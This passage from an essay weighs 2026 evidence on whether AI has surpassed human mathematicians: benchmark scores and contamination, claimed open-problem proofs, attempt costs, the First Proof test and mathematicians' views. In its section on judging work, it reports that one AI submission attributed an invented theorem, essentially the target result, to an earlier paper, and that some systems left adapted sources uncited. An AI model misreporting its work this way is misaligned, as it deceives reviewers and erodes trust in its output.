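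OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has the solutions to 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems. This could have given its models an advantage, but GPT-5.4 Pro solved a smaller share of the problems OpenAI could see (25%) than of those it couldn't (55%).

These scores have no measured human baseline. Each problem can be solved by at least its author, so the problem writers together would score 100%. An individual mathematician would probably score far lower, because the problems come from many fields. Astra is therefore likely to beat any one person on this test, mainly because it covers more fields, but the test can't show that it is better than the specialists on their own problems.

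### Open statements

Nobody knows the answer to an open problem, so solving one is stronger evidence. Three results from 2026 stand out.

In May, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points in a set on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, the model was general-purpose, and OpenAI was testing it on a collection of Erdős problems.

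In September, about 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to settle the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. They proved that the equations of fluid flow can "blow up", or produce infinite speeds, under a smooth outside force.

In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean community certified it the next day.

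The human baseline for these problems is everyone who has tried them. This is the strongest baseline available, because nobody can object that the testers recruited weak mathematicians or gave them too little time. But it is stronger for some open problems than for others. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that many of the Erdős problems AI has solved were obscure and needed only simple changes to known techniques. They consider the unit distance conjecture and two others exceptions, because mathematicians had written many papers about them.

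People score 0% on any list of open problems, because a problem leaves the list when somebody solves it. An AI that solves one has done what nobody else had managed, but that doesn't show whether AI or people would more often be first to solve a new problem if both started on it at the same time.

Counting only complete solutions can also undervalue AI. Six weeks before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an OpenAI model proved a weaker result about the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the primes are spaced. Under the hypothesis, all the relevant zeros have real part 1/2. The model proved that none has a real part above 7/8 (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026). This limits the error in the standard prediction for the number of primes below *x* to roughly *x*^(7/8), compared with roughly *x*^(1/2) under the full hypothesis. At *x* = 10¹⁶, these are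 about 10¹⁴ and 10⁸. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich said of the weaker result that for a human "it would be an instant Fields Medal" (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026), but a tally of solved problems would leave it out.

### Failed attempts and costs

In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (April 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao described AI's achievements as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures." In August, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems that had been open for at least a decade and said each had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, noted that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

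OpenAI's next release, in October, did give a number of attempts. The company had posed about 4,000 problems to a model and published results on 372 of them. The success rate depends on what counts as a success:

| Standard | Problems | Share of those posed |
|---|---|---|
| Any published result | 372 | 9% |
| Full solution | about 234 | 6% |
| Result with a complete Lean proof at release | about 156 | 4% |

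Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level.

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the computation for an average result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that this costs between $100 and $1,000. OpenAI made about 17 attempts per full solution, so if failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each full solution cost between $1,700 and $17,000.

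The most famous results cost much more. TechSpot reports that OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing for the Navier–Stokes problem. Ten thousand agents ran for 88 hours, which adds up to about 100 years of continuous work. On the scale of strength, the result was beyond anyone alive, but few could pay for the effort it took. The cost can't be compared with that of a human solution because no person had solved the problem.

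Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports a controlled test of five models' success rates and costs. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose 68 statements that he considered important and difficult. Each model had one attempt at each statement, with a budget of $300, and had to write its proofs in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other models solved none.

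Epoch then gave Astra more attempts and larger budgets, which brought its total to five solved problems. Each successful attempt cost between $47 and $1,384, but all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per problem solved. Astra succeeded in all six attempts at one problem and all four at another, but it also made 172 attempts at problems it never solved. Repeated attempts therefore helped with a few problems near the limit of its ability, but not with most of the others.

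The requirement to use Lean makes the test harder. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on an earlier result that nobody had yet formalised. A model may find a correct argument but reach its spending limit before it can write the full proof in Lean.

By the end of October, mathematicians and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 statements, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's October release. The share solved rose from 3% to 25% in two months, but the 25% counts solutions by anyone, including those found with other models or larger budgets.

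The division of tasks affects this score too. Three of the 68 statements concern one problem, the smallest number of colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points one unit apart share a colour. The answer is 5, 6 or 7, and each possibility is a separate statement. Proving any one would disprove the other two, so a single theorem could raise a model's score by more than 4 percentage points. Seven other problems concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairs all have different sums. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that one new insight could conceivably solve all seven.

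### What mathematicians contributed

Alpöge guided the approach to Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis until, in Alpöge's words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The result therefore shows that a leading mathematician with AI can do what mathematicians without it could not, but it is weaker evidence about what Claude would have done without that guidance.

The human contribution to the Navier–Stokes proof is in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by him and Alpöge. OpenAI denies seeing that work. If Buckmaster is right, people supplied an important idea and the agents carried it out. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge, also with extensive help from AI, released a proof that the equations can blow up without any outside force.

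The October release is better evidence of what AI can do alone. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of its results came from a single prompt to a single agent. People still chose the problems and had written the literature the model drew on. But mathematicians also rely on earlier work, so the model's use of it doesn't make comparing the two unfair.

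### A test with human solutions

In June 2026, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues tested AI on ten mathematical problems that people had already solved but not published (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). The problems came from the contributors' own research, and each had a proof of at most eight pages. The group first gave the candidate problems to several models for up to 30 minutes, and none of these models solved any of the final ten.

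The organisers then ran four AI systems themselves, without human help, for at most 24 hours. They recruited thirty specialists to review the solutions without knowing which system had written them. Each solution received one of four ratings: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. The first two counted as a pass.

| System | Passed | Essentially flawless | Total cost | Cost per pass |
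|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 6 | 2 | $3,186 | $531 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | 5 | 1 | $4,799 | $960 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 | 2 | $117 | $23 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 1 | 0 | $1,014 | $1,014 |

Seven of the ten problems had a passing solution from at least one system, but only three had an essentially flawless one. ProofCouncil lost its attempt at one problem to technical faults, which also disrupted Momus's run. ProofCouncil and Moonshot were both built mainly on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, so most of the extra money spent on them led to little or no improvement in the number of passes.

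Nature reported that the models fell short of top mathematicians, and Husain (2026) went further in *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won*. The models did score lower than the contributors, but the contributors' score was 100% by construction, just as people's score on open problems is 0%. The human baseline also combined ten separate individuals or teams, each working on a problem from their own research with no time limit. Few mathematicians could have passed on six problems from such different fields within a day. The AI was also at a disadvantage because the problems chosen were ones that the first models had failed.

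The time people had spent on a problem did not reliably predict how hard it would be for AI. Two systems essentially flawlessly solved a problem that came out of four to five months of work by two mathematicians. No system made substantial progress on another problem, which had taken its author about two weeks at a third of his working time.

First Proof tested only publicly available systems. Harvard FAS reports that the organisers turned down offers to include companies' more advanced internal models. The test therefore did not measure the best AI that existed in June.

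Later models have surpassed the level of proof that First Proof measured. Adamczewski and Bloom suggest that such problems may no longer challenge current AI, and the Riemann hypothesis had gone unsolved for far longer than any problem in the test. Running new models on the same ten problems would not give a fair comparison, because the solutions have been public since 10 June. The organisers planned a third batch of new problems for August to October.

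### Choosing questions

Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding good conjectures, definitions and frameworks at least as important as proving statements, but say they have no concrete proposal for testing AI on this work. This part of mathematics therefore has no score or human baseline.

To produce a long proof, an AI must choose many smaller questions, such as which intermediate statements to prove, but it can judge them by whether they help reach the target. Deciding whether a target is worth pursuing is a different skill, and people made that decision for most of the results above. Erdős posed his problems, Bloom selected 68 of them, and OpenAI supplied the list of 4,000.

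Events after OpenAI's August release suggest how much the choice of question matters. Zvi relays in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that two older models, Sol and Fable, then proved one of the ten results in ordinary chats. Apparently, nobody had asked them the right question before. But users had also learned from the news that the problem was solvable and what the answer was, which is a substantial hint.

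### Judging other people's work

Lean can check that a proof is correct, but somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. Bloom did this for the statements that Epoch's software had translated. Lean also can't show whether a theorem is interesting or a research plan is promising.

The AI systems in First Proof were poor at detecting problems in their own solutions. Of the 39 solutions they submitted, 22 failed, and the editors' summaries of only about a quarter of these mention signs that the system had detected a problem. One submission attributed an invented theorem to an earlier paper, and that theorem was essentially the statement the system was supposed to prove.

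*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models judge research plans in AI safety. Models saw 92 pairs of proposals and chose the better one in each. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. Guessing would give 50%, so the model was a little over a third of the way from guessing to human level. With only 92 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for its score runs from about 50% to 70%, which barely excludes guessing, if at all.

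Newer models did no better in November. Sarah Wang (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* that two other new models scored near chance. These models are much better at proving theorems than their predecessors, so skill at proof doesn't seem to produce this kind of judgement.

This is only indirect evidence about mathematics. The value of a safety proposal depends on experiments that nobody has run and on risks that experts dispute, whereas mathematicians can often judge a theorem by what it implies and who has tried to prove it. Models are also trained on centuries of mathematics, including records of which results later proved important, but on relatively little safety research. A model could therefore judge mathematics better than safety proposals. *TASTE* also measured agreement with experts, who may be wrong. It tested a choice between plans, which is closer to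 choosing questions than to reviewing a finished proof.

### Explaining results

In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) divides the life of a solution into five stages. Someone has to find a proof, verify it and explain it clearly. Other mathematicians then absorb it into their own work, and finally it enters the textbooks. AI has sped up the first two stages the most. Tao expects proofs to accumulate faster than people can understand them.

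He calls AI's record on explanation "decidedly mixed". The grammar is nearly flawless, but the text often explains trivial steps at length and the new ideas too briefly. First Proof's referees found the same pattern and also flagged missing or incorrect references in more than half of the solutions. Three systems solved a problem by adapting an earlier paper by the problem's author, and two of them did not cite that paper.

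The ratings hardly reflected poor exposition or references, because any correct and comprehensible solution received at least "minor revisions". One solution passed although the reviewers agreed that it was too badly written to publish. If passing had required clear explanation, the AI systems would have scored lower.

On one problem, however, the referees thought ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution might be slightly better explained than a typical human one. A proper comparison would test how well mathematicians understood the same result after learning it from an AI's explanation or a person's.

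Better writing might not solve the whole problem. Tao argues that a proof can be too polished, because signs of struggle in human writing, such as an unusually careful step, show readers where to slow down. Authors can also describe their false starts. For the October release, OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the 372 problems. The company says it will improve its explanations and references and fund workshops to help people understand the results.

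### What mathematicians make of the claim

Mathematicians disagree less about the theorems than about how much of the subject those theorems represent. Kontorovich ranked one AI result with the best human work. Tao told Quanta Magazine that models were "very good at scouring big lists of problems for low-hanging fruit", a tedious job that people don't want to do. This is a claim that AI is better than people at particular tasks, and the evidence supports it.

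Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, comes closer to accepting the broader claim. Plus Magazine (2026) reports that he expects AI to become superhuman at mathematics within a few years, including at proposing conjectures and useful definitions. This is a forecast, and Tsimerman was about to take a temporary job at Google DeepMind. But it covers the work that existing tests leave out, so it is more informative than another prediction about proofs.

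Others argue that proving more theorems would not settle whether AI has surpassed humans in mathematics. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) states that mathematics also produces understanding, clarity and judgement, which people need in order to use it and ask new questions. More than two dozen Fields Medal winners signed an open letter warning that the rush to solve problems threatens the purpose of research.

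*Navigating the AI crisis* (2026) argues that AI can assert new truths while adding almost nothing to collective understanding, and that mathematics is by definition a human practice. Under that definition, AI could not surpass people at mathematics whatever it proved, so no experiment could test whether it had.

Some evidence counts against the argument about understanding. The unit distance disproof used a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. Within days, according to Quanta Magazine, related techniques had solved other important problems. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research.
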